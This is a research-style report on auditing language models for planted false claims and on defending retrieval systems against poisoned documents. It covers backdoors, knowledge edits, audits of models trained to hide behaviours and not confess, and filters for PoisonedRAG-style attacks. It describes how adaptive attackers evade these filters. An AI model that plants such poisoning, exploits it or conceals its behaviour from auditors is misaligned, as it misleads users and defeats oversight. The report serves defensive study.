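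Even then, an auditor can't tell a planted error from an ordinary one by looking at the answer alone. Suppose a clean model gives the wrong maximum dose for 5% of 10,000 obscure medicines. An auditor who checked every answer would find 500 errors, and an attack that planted a wrong dose for Zelvorin would add one more.

The closest case in the ToxScreen collection is a set of models trained to write negatively about Elon Musk whenever he came up. The attack succeeded in 55% to 100% of relevant answers, depending on the model, and needed no added trigger word or phrase. Hughes and colleagues consider it the stealthiest attack in their collection, because a defender who doesn't already suspect the target can't find it by searching for trigger tokens.

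The attack did leave one indirect sign. Models trained to write negatively, about Musk or in general, had scores on TruthfulQA, a standard test of truthfulness, that differed by up to 10 percentage points from those of clean models with otherwise matching finetuning. Oddly, the poisoned models usually scored higher. A developer could notice the difference only by comparing the model with a clean version, and it wouldn't reveal the subject of the attack. Training a model to give one wrong dose would probably change the score much less.

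### Auditing without a suspected claim

An auditor with no particular suspicion can question a model widely and look for patterns. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) tested how well this works on 56 models, each built with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and trained not to admit to it. An agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5 questioned each model and then made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. A run succeeded if any guess was right.

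The agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs using conversation alone. The best additional tool, which used another model to write many openings for the audited model to continue as plain text outside the chat format, raised this to 58.0%. Tools that examined activations helped less. One that pushed models towards honesty lowered success to 22.3%, partly because it led them to report faults they didn't have.

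Models trained on synthetic documents were the easiest to audit. With the best tool, the agent succeeded in 83% to 87% of runs on them, probably because continuing plain text resembles how they learned the behaviour. The hardest models to audit were trained on example conversations and then trained more strongly not to confess. The agent's average success rate on them, across all tools, was 22.2%.

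The result for document-trained models is encouraging, since poisoned web pages are also documents. But each of those models had trained on 40,000 documents about its behaviour, and many of the behaviours could appear in answers on many subjects. A false dose appears only when someone asks about Zelvorin or a closely related subject. Every model in the test also had a behaviour to find, so Sheshadri and colleagues didn't measure how often the agent would wrongly flag a clean model.

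### Checking answers against a knowledge graph

Another approach is to check the model's answers and leave its weights alone. Alber and colleagues, who planted false medical text in a training dataset, also tested software that does this. It extracts medical claims from an answer, each consisting of two terms and the relation between them, such as "drug X treats disease Y". It flags any claim it can't find in a biomedical knowledge graph, a database of established relations. The software caught 91.9% of harmful passages, with an F1 score of 85.7%, which implies that about one in five flagged passages was harmless.

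The screen needs no trigger, no earlier version of the model and no list of suspected claims. It could catch a false claim from either a retrieved page or the weights, so it can't show an investigator which route the claim took. It is also limited to the facts in the graph. If the graph lists the diseases Zelvorin treats but not its maximum dose, the screen can't be used to check whether that dose is 20 mg or 200 mg.

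| Method | Must the auditor know the trigger? | Clean earlier version? | List of suspected claims? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier for edited facts | No | No, but it needs practice edits on a related model | Yes |
| EditScope | No | No, but it needs practice edits | No |
| Comparing activations | No | Yes | No |
| Microsoft's scanner | No | No | No |
| Trying candidate triggers | It must be among the strings tried | No | No, but the auditor must know the kind of harm |
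| Investigator agent | No | No | No |
| Knowledge-graph screen | No | No | No, but it needs a database of correct facts |

### Whether removing a claim requires full retraining

A full retrain is the most thorough option, and according to DFRLab the only fix. But it works only if the developer first finds and removes the poisoned pages, because training on the same data could teach the model the same claim again.

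Ordinary post-training can weaken a planted preference even when the developer doesn't know it exists. SFT removed most of the effect in Graf and colleagues' experiments, but their models were small. Zhang and colleagues still measured planted beliefs after both SFT and preference training.

A developer that knows the claim is false can train against it directly. Slocum and colleagues used synthetic documents to replace true facts, and the same method should also work for replacing a false dose with the right one, though they didn't test it on falsehoods planted in pretraining. The documents should state that the maximum is 20 mg, because text that only denies the 200 mg figure can reinforce it.

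If the claim came from a knowledge edit, the developer may be able to reverse it without knowing what it was. Youssef and colleagues split the edited matrix into a sum of simple parts,

W′ = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + … + σᵣuᵣvᵣᵀ,

ordered from the largest σ to the smallest. Here each σ is the size of one part of the weight matrix. ROME's change is strong enough to dominate the first few parts, so the team deleted the k largest and kept the rest. They tested this on 310 edits per model, judging each answer by its next token.

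| Model | Parts deleted (k) | Original answer restored | Planted answer remained |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 11 | 94.5% | 1.3% |
| GPT-J | 14 | 80.0% | 2.3% |
| Llama 3 8B | 15 | 80.0% | 6.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 13 | 62.9% | 26.1% |

In the remaining cases, the model gave some other answer, which can also happen when finetuning erases an edit. For example, one model originally gave Canada as the singer Doug Paisley's country of citizenship. The edit changed this answer to Belgium, and reversing the edit changed it to the United States.

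These edits can be reversed because they seem to hide the old fact without erasing it. Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026), in *One Mask to Rule Them All*, found a single set of weights that many different ROME and MEMIT edits depend on. Setting these weights to zero, which removed 4.5% to 15.3% of the weights in one edited layer, made the model prefer the original answer again for 68% to 82% of edits not used to find the set. Blocking the same weights before editing cut the success rate of new edits from 98% to 38%.

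These repairs are unlikely to work on a claim learned in pretraining, because such a claim isn't a separate change to one or a few layers. A model that learned about Zelvorin only from poisoned comments also has no original answer to restore.

Deleting weights more broadly is riskier. Hughes and colleagues removed half of the attention heads from their backdoored models. Compliance with harmful requests fell from about 21% to 10%, but the models' scores on a general-knowledge test also fell by about a quarter. A backdoor that made answers negative was harder to remove. When the team deleted 90% of the weights or components, negative answers rose from 46% to 61–81%, and general knowledge fell to the level of guessing. More specialised training can do better. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* cites targeted latent adversarial training, which improved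 backdoor removal in tested models without knowledge of the trigger.

Unlearning, which trains a model to stop producing particular knowledge, can also leave that knowledge recoverable. In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (2024), Deeb and Roger finetuned models on some of the facts that unlearning had supposedly removed, then tested them on other removed facts that couldn't be guessed from the first group. The models regained 88% of their pre-unlearning accuracy. If a planted dose behaves the same way, later finetuning on related medical text could bring "200 mg" back, so a developer should repeat its questions about Zelvorin after every further round of training.

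## Protecting and auditing retrieval

The operator of a search system can delete a page that gives the wrong dose of Zelvorin once someone reports it. Keeping the page from affecting answers before then is harder.

An operator can act at several points between the index and the answer. When the page arrives, it can refuse unknown publishers or screen the text. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) describes provenance controls for this stage that track where each document came from. When someone asks about Zelvorin, the search engine can rank trusted publishers higher, and a filter can then discard suspicious passages before the model reads them. The operator can also change how the model uses the remaining passages, for instance by having it answer from each one separately.

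### Why the first defences failed

Zou and colleagues tried four simple defences against their own PoisonedRAG attack. One was to have GPT-4 reword each question before the search, so that the planted texts might no longer match it. This helped only slightly, because the retriever compares meanings and a reworded question means the same thing.

They also looked for planted texts with unusually high perplexity, but GPT-4 had written the false passages, which were as fluent as the genuine ones. In *Ranking Is Not Deciding*, Kumar and Sahaym (2026) later set a perplexity threshold meant to flag 1% of clean texts, but it missed all of PoisonedRAG's passages on Natural Questions.

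Removing exact duplicates changed nothing, because GPT-4 had worded each passage differently. Retrieving 50 texts instead of five helped more but didn't stop the attack, and an attacker can respond by planting more texts.

Retrieving more documents helps only if the extra ones contain the right answer. Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, found that for most Natural Questions queries, only one of the top five texts contained it. When they added more correct texts to the database, PoisonedRAG's success rate fell from 62% to 11%, then to 3% as they added more. The correct texts pushed many planted ones out of the results and contradicted the rest. The success rate of the stronger version of CorruptRAG, which needs only one planted text, fell from 88% to 50%, then to 20%. Adding correct texts protects well-documented subjects,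 but if the only genuine source on Zelvorin is its leaflet, there is little to add.

### Answering from each passage separately

*Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) presents RobustRAG, a defence that limits how much any one passage can influence the answer. Its simplest form, for multiple-choice questions, works as follows.

1. Give the model the question with one retrieved passage and record its answer. If the passage contains nothing relevant, the model should say "I don't know".
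2. Repeat this for every other passage, so that no passage can affect the answer drawn from another.
3. Count the answers and return the most common one.

Each planted passage can add only one vote, so if the leading answer's margin among the clean passages is larger than the number of planted passages, the planted text cannot change the result, however it is worded.

| Passages | Votes for 20 mg | Votes for 200 mg | "I don't know" | Result |
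|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 planted; all 8 clean ones give the dose | 8 | 2 | 0 | 20 mg, guaranteed |
| 2 planted; 3 of 8 clean ones give the dose | 3 | 2 | 5 | 20 mg, guaranteed |
| 6 planted; all 4 clean ones give the dose | 4 | 6 | 0 | 200 mg |

The guarantee therefore assumes that useful clean passages outnumber planted ones. Clean passages that don't mention the dose don't count toward this majority. Xiang and colleagues point out that without it, even a person couldn't answer reliably from the passages alone.

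For free-text answers, a simple vote would treat "20 mg" and "the maximum is 20 mg" as different. RobustRAG instead extracts keywords from each answer, counts each keyword once per answer, and keeps those that appear at least

μ = min(αn, β)

times, where n is the number of passages that produced an answer. The model then answers from the surviving keywords, listed alphabetically, without seeing the passages. The team's usual settings for short answers were α = 0.2 and β = 3. In the first row of the table, these give a threshold of 2, so "200 mg" would just survive and the model would have to choose between the two doses. The stricter settings for long answers (0.4 and 4) raise the threshold to 4 and exclude it.

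Xiang and colleagues could guarantee a correct answer to 38% of the short questions in one dataset when one passage in ten was planted, whatever the attacker wrote. They could guarantee none when five were planted. Actual attacks with one planted passage succeeded 37% to 100% of the time without the defence and at most 15% of the time with it.

The loss in accuracy depends on the model and the questions. Xiang and colleagues mostly found little loss on short questions. But Zhou, Lee and colleagues (2025) found in *TrustRAG* that RobustRAG reduced GPT-4o's accuracy on unpoisoned Natural Questions from 76% to 45%. Answering from each page separately also works badly when the model has to combine facts from different pages.

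### Keeping the documents that agree

*ReliabilityRAG* (Shen, Imana and colleagues, 2025) also starts with a separate answer from each document. A second model checks every pair of answers for contradictions, and the system keeps the largest set of documents whose answers don't contradict one another. If two sets are equally large, it keeps the one with higher-ranked documents. The language model then reads that set together, so it can combine facts from several documents.

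If two of the ten pages were planted, the largest consistent set would be the eight clean pages. If six were planted, the largest set would be those six, which agree on 200 mg, and ranking wouldn't help because it only breaks ties.

Shen and colleagues proved that the chance of keeping a planted document approaches zero as the number of documents grows, if at most a fifth are planted and the contradiction checker makes few enough errors. The proof gives no guarantee for a set as small as ten documents. The checker's errors can also make the method discard clean documents. In Kumar and Sahaym's reimplementation, it discarded 42% of them.

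### When most of the evidence is false

The assumption behind both methods fails in a data void, because the attacker may have written most of the relevant pages. Even one such page can be enough. Suppose nine of the ten passages retrieved for a question about Zelvorin don't mention the dose and the tenth gives 200 mg. RobustRAG then has n = 1, which lowers the keyword threshold to 0.2. "200 mg" appears once, so it passes, and there is no other dose to compare it with. The threshold is designed to fall this way because the system could otherwise discard every keyword when few pages have an answer.

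ReliabilityRAG would probably keep the planted page too, because pages that don't mention the dose don't contradict it. An operator could require two independent sources before the system gives a dose. But the system would then refuse to answer when the official leaflet was the only source, and an attacker could get around the rule by publishing on two sites.

### Using the model's memory as a check

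Zhou and colleagues' defence, TrustRAG, can work even when most of the retrieved texts are false. Its first stage divides the retrieved texts into two clusters by comparing their vectors, and removes a cluster if its texts are unusually alike. It also measures word overlap so that it doesn't discard clean texts that share a cluster with one planted text.

In the second stage, the model writes out relevant information from its training. It then groups the documents that agree, discards conflicting or irrelevant ones, and judges whether this information or the documents are more reliable. The table shows how often PoisonedRAG succeeded against Llama 3.1 8B on Natural Questions.

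| Share of texts planted | No defence | RobustRAG | TrustRAG, clustering only | TrustRAG, both stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 73% | 27% | 50% | 9% |
| 40% | 93% | 46% | 2% | 1% |
| 60% | 97% | 63% | 3% | 1% |
| 80% | 98% | 75% | 19% | 1% |
| 100% | 98% | 83% | 6% | 2% |

Clustering does little against a single planted text, because it has no near-copies. The second stage handles most of those cases. Even when every text was false, TrustRAG answered 83% of the questions correctly, and those answers must have come mainly from the model's memory. That is possible for Natural Questions, where the same model answered 70% correctly without documents. But a model that never learned the right dose of Zelvorin has no remembered answer to compare with the page.

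*Astute RAG* (2024) uses memory in a similar way. It has the model write passages from its own knowledge and compares them with the retrieved ones. The model may write fewer passages, or none, when it knows little. Zhang and colleagues benchmarked both methods with GPT-4o-mini and five retrieved texts. These are their results on Natural Questions.

| Defence | PoisonedRAG succeeds | Correct answers | CorruptRAG succeeds | Correct answers |
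|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62% | 27% | 88% | 4% |
| Rewording | 62% | 25% | 83% | 4% |
| Perplexity filter | 60% | 27% | 89% | 4% |
| Astute RAG | 58% | 39% | 69% | 23% |
| RobustRAG | 31% | 43% | 26% | 46% |
| TrustRAG | 5% | 68% | 4% | 70% |

Another attack in the benchmark, Phantom, never worked on the undefended system, so its results show roughly how much the defences reduce accuracy when there is no effective attack. Accuracy was 99% with no defence, 84% with RobustRAG and 82% with TrustRAG. Zhou and colleagues, by contrast, found that TrustRAG usually matched or improved accuracy on clean data. GPT-4o-mini already answered nearly all the Phantom questions correctly without a defence, so adding one could hardly have improved its accuracy there.

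### Filtering by word density

Edemacu, Shashidhar and colleagues, in *Defending Against Knowledge Poisoning Attacks During Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, noticed that PoisonedRAG's texts repeat words from the question and the false answer. Their filter, FilterRAG, has a small model answer the question from each text, then computes

density = (occurrences of words similar to those in the question or answer) / (number of different words in the text).

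It discards any text with a density of 0.2 or more. A 30-word text with nine such occurrences and no repeated words would score 0.3 and be discarded, while a leaflet with 300 different words and 15 occurrences would score 0.05 and be kept.

With GPT-4, FilterRAG cut PoisonedRAG's success rate from 90% to 9% on HotpotQA, from 82% to 9% on MS-MARCO and from 87% to 3% on Natural Questions. Accuracy was 1 to 4 percentage points below that of a system with no planted texts. On HotpotQA, the system with no planted texts also gave the attacker's answer 9% of the time, so the filter removed essentially all of the attack's effect there.

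The results depend heavily on the threshold, however. On MS-MARCO, lowering it to 0.1 reduced the attack's success rate to 5% but cut accuracy from 84% to 62%, because the filter discarded too many clean texts. Raising it to 0.3 let the attack succeed 20% of the time. The test covered only PoisonedRAG, with four retrieved texts per question, two of them planted. A short official notice containing only "The maximum daily dose of Zelvorin is 20 mg" would be dense in the same words, so the filter might remove it.

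### Filters that recognise the test

A filter may detect a pattern in how researchers built their test texts and miss false claims that lack it. Kumar and Sahaym removed one such pattern from PoisonedRAG's passages and changed nothing else. The retriever still returned 93% of the passages for their target questions, but the share that one published filter missed rose from 19% to 76%.

A filter can rank texts well and still classify them badly. In one study, after one change to a set of medical texts, the researchers' own scorer still had an AUC of 0.953, meaning that it usually gave planted texts higher scores than clean ones. But it missed 98.6% of the planted texts because they now scored below its fixed threshold. Resetting the threshold to allow 5% false alarms reduced this to 32.1%. After the same change, TrustRAG's clustering stage went from missing none of the planted texts to missing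 82.7%.

Of 21 published evaluations that Kumar and Sahaym reviewed, 12 didn't report how often the defence wrongly flagged clean texts at the threshold it used. An operator needs that figure to estimate how many flagged texts are actually planted. If one retrieved text in 1,000 is planted, and a filter catches 95% of planted texts but wrongly flags 5% of clean ones, only about 2 of every 100 texts it flags will be planted.

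More elaborate defences combine several checks. *TRIS* (2026) reduced the PoisonedRAG attack's success rate on three datasets from 67%, 87% and 64% to 3%, 14% and 4%. Accuracy recovered from 13–33% under attack to 58–76%. When an attacker who knew the design reworded the planted texts, the attack succeeded on 15% of questions in the Natural Questions dataset with the final consistency check and 32% without it. The checks added about 16 to 19 seconds per question, a long wait for a chatbot user.

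*TriShieldRAG* (Mohanty, Patel and colleagues, 2026) screens documents on entry, ranks them by trust, and has models from three companies check the answer. This cut the PoisonedRAG attack's success rate from 79% to 1%. The researchers then imitated an attacker who knew about the screening and changed only the documents' format. All 500 documents passed the screening, and the attack succeeded 62% of the time, compared with 56% with no defence.

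The later checks failed together because they relied on the same retrieved texts. In one test, the three models' answers agreed 96% of the time while the attack succeeded on nearly 99% of questions. Using models from different companies doesn't make their answers independent if they are all given the same false pages. RobustRAG gets more independent answers from a single model by giving it one passage at a time.

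### Search ranking, blocked sites and cautious models

On the open web, an attacker first has to get a page into the search results. Shen and colleagues argue that defences should use search rank because search companies have spent more than two decades resisting manipulation. Xiang and colleagues had earlier treated rank and date as unreliable, since an attacker can influence both. Rank is probably more useful on subjects with many established sources than on one like a made-up hot-dog championship, where a journalist's page had no competition.

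Blocking domains works best when the claim appears on a few sites that the attacker controls. It is less useful against a network like Pravda, whose posts on VK still reached Copilot.

The choice of model also matters. Zhang and colleagues compared ten models and found that Claude resisted planted texts much better than the others. But a cautious model doesn't solve the problem of data voids. Even Claude Sonnet 4.6, which did best in the later tests with real Google results, usually accepts a false statement when it has nothing to compare it with.

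### Logging and replaying an answer

None of these defences catches everything, so an operator must also be able to investigate an answer afterwards. For each answer, the system should save the search queries, the exact text of all retrieved passages in the order the model received them, the rest of the context and the model version. Web addresses alone aren't enough, because an attacker can remove a false claim from a page after the chatbot has repeated it. The log should also include any saved memories, since these can introduce a false claim without a search. The logs contain users' questions, including medical ones, so the operator has to restrict access and decide how long to keep them.

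When a user reports "200 mg", the operator can replay the question in several ways.

1. Run the same model with the saved context, perhaps 20 times, to see how often it gives the false dose.
2. Remove every passage that supports 200 mg, keep everything else, and run it again.
3. Remove all retrieved passages and saved memories, and run it once more.
4. Repeat the original search on an older version of the index, from before the suspicious page arrived.

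Suppose the model gives the false dose in 18 of 20 runs with the full context and in none after the operator removes two passages. The false answer then depended on having at least one of those passages in the context. Removing only one might have changed nothing, because the other could have been enough. This replay is more reliable than switching search off in a chatbot, because the operator can keep the model, instructions and remaining documents the same.

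*RAGuard* (2026) runs a leave-one-out test on the retrieved documents while answering, so it could also miss two planted pages that support each other.

Old versions of the index show when a page was added and whether its text has changed. Together with the logs, they let the company find other users whose questions retrieved the page. If the company updated its model and its index in the same week, it also needs the old model to tell which update changed the answer. A company that relies on another firm's search engine usually can't restore an old index, but it can save the passages it received.

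### When a poisoned memory defeats a clean index

Filters for retrieved text examine only documents, so they can't detect a false dose that the model learned in training. If every page in the index is accurate, the filters correctly find nothing wrong. The model may still give the false dose of 200 mg when the pages don't mention the dose. Rerunning the question without documents can show that the model gives this dose from memory, but someone has to suspect the answer first.

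Some retrieval defences could make poisoned training data more harmful. They rest on the principle, stated in *After Retrieval, Before Generation* (2025), that a model should follow its own knowledge when that knowledge is reliable and the documents are wrong. TrustRAG and Astute RAG leave the model to judge when this is the case. A model that learned "200 mg" from poisoned training data could therefore decide that the official leaflet is wrong and discard it.

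RobustRAG's version for long answers carries a similar risk. It adds up the next-word probabilities from the separate passages, and if no word leads clearly, it uses the word the model would choose without documents. If the passages about Zelvorin disagree, the dose in the answer could come from the planted memory.

Systems that search only when the model seems to need it also depend on the model's memory. In Zhang and colleagues' benchmark, one such system resisted poisoned documents well because it often skipped retrieval. A model confident in a planted dose might skip the search that would have found the leaflet.
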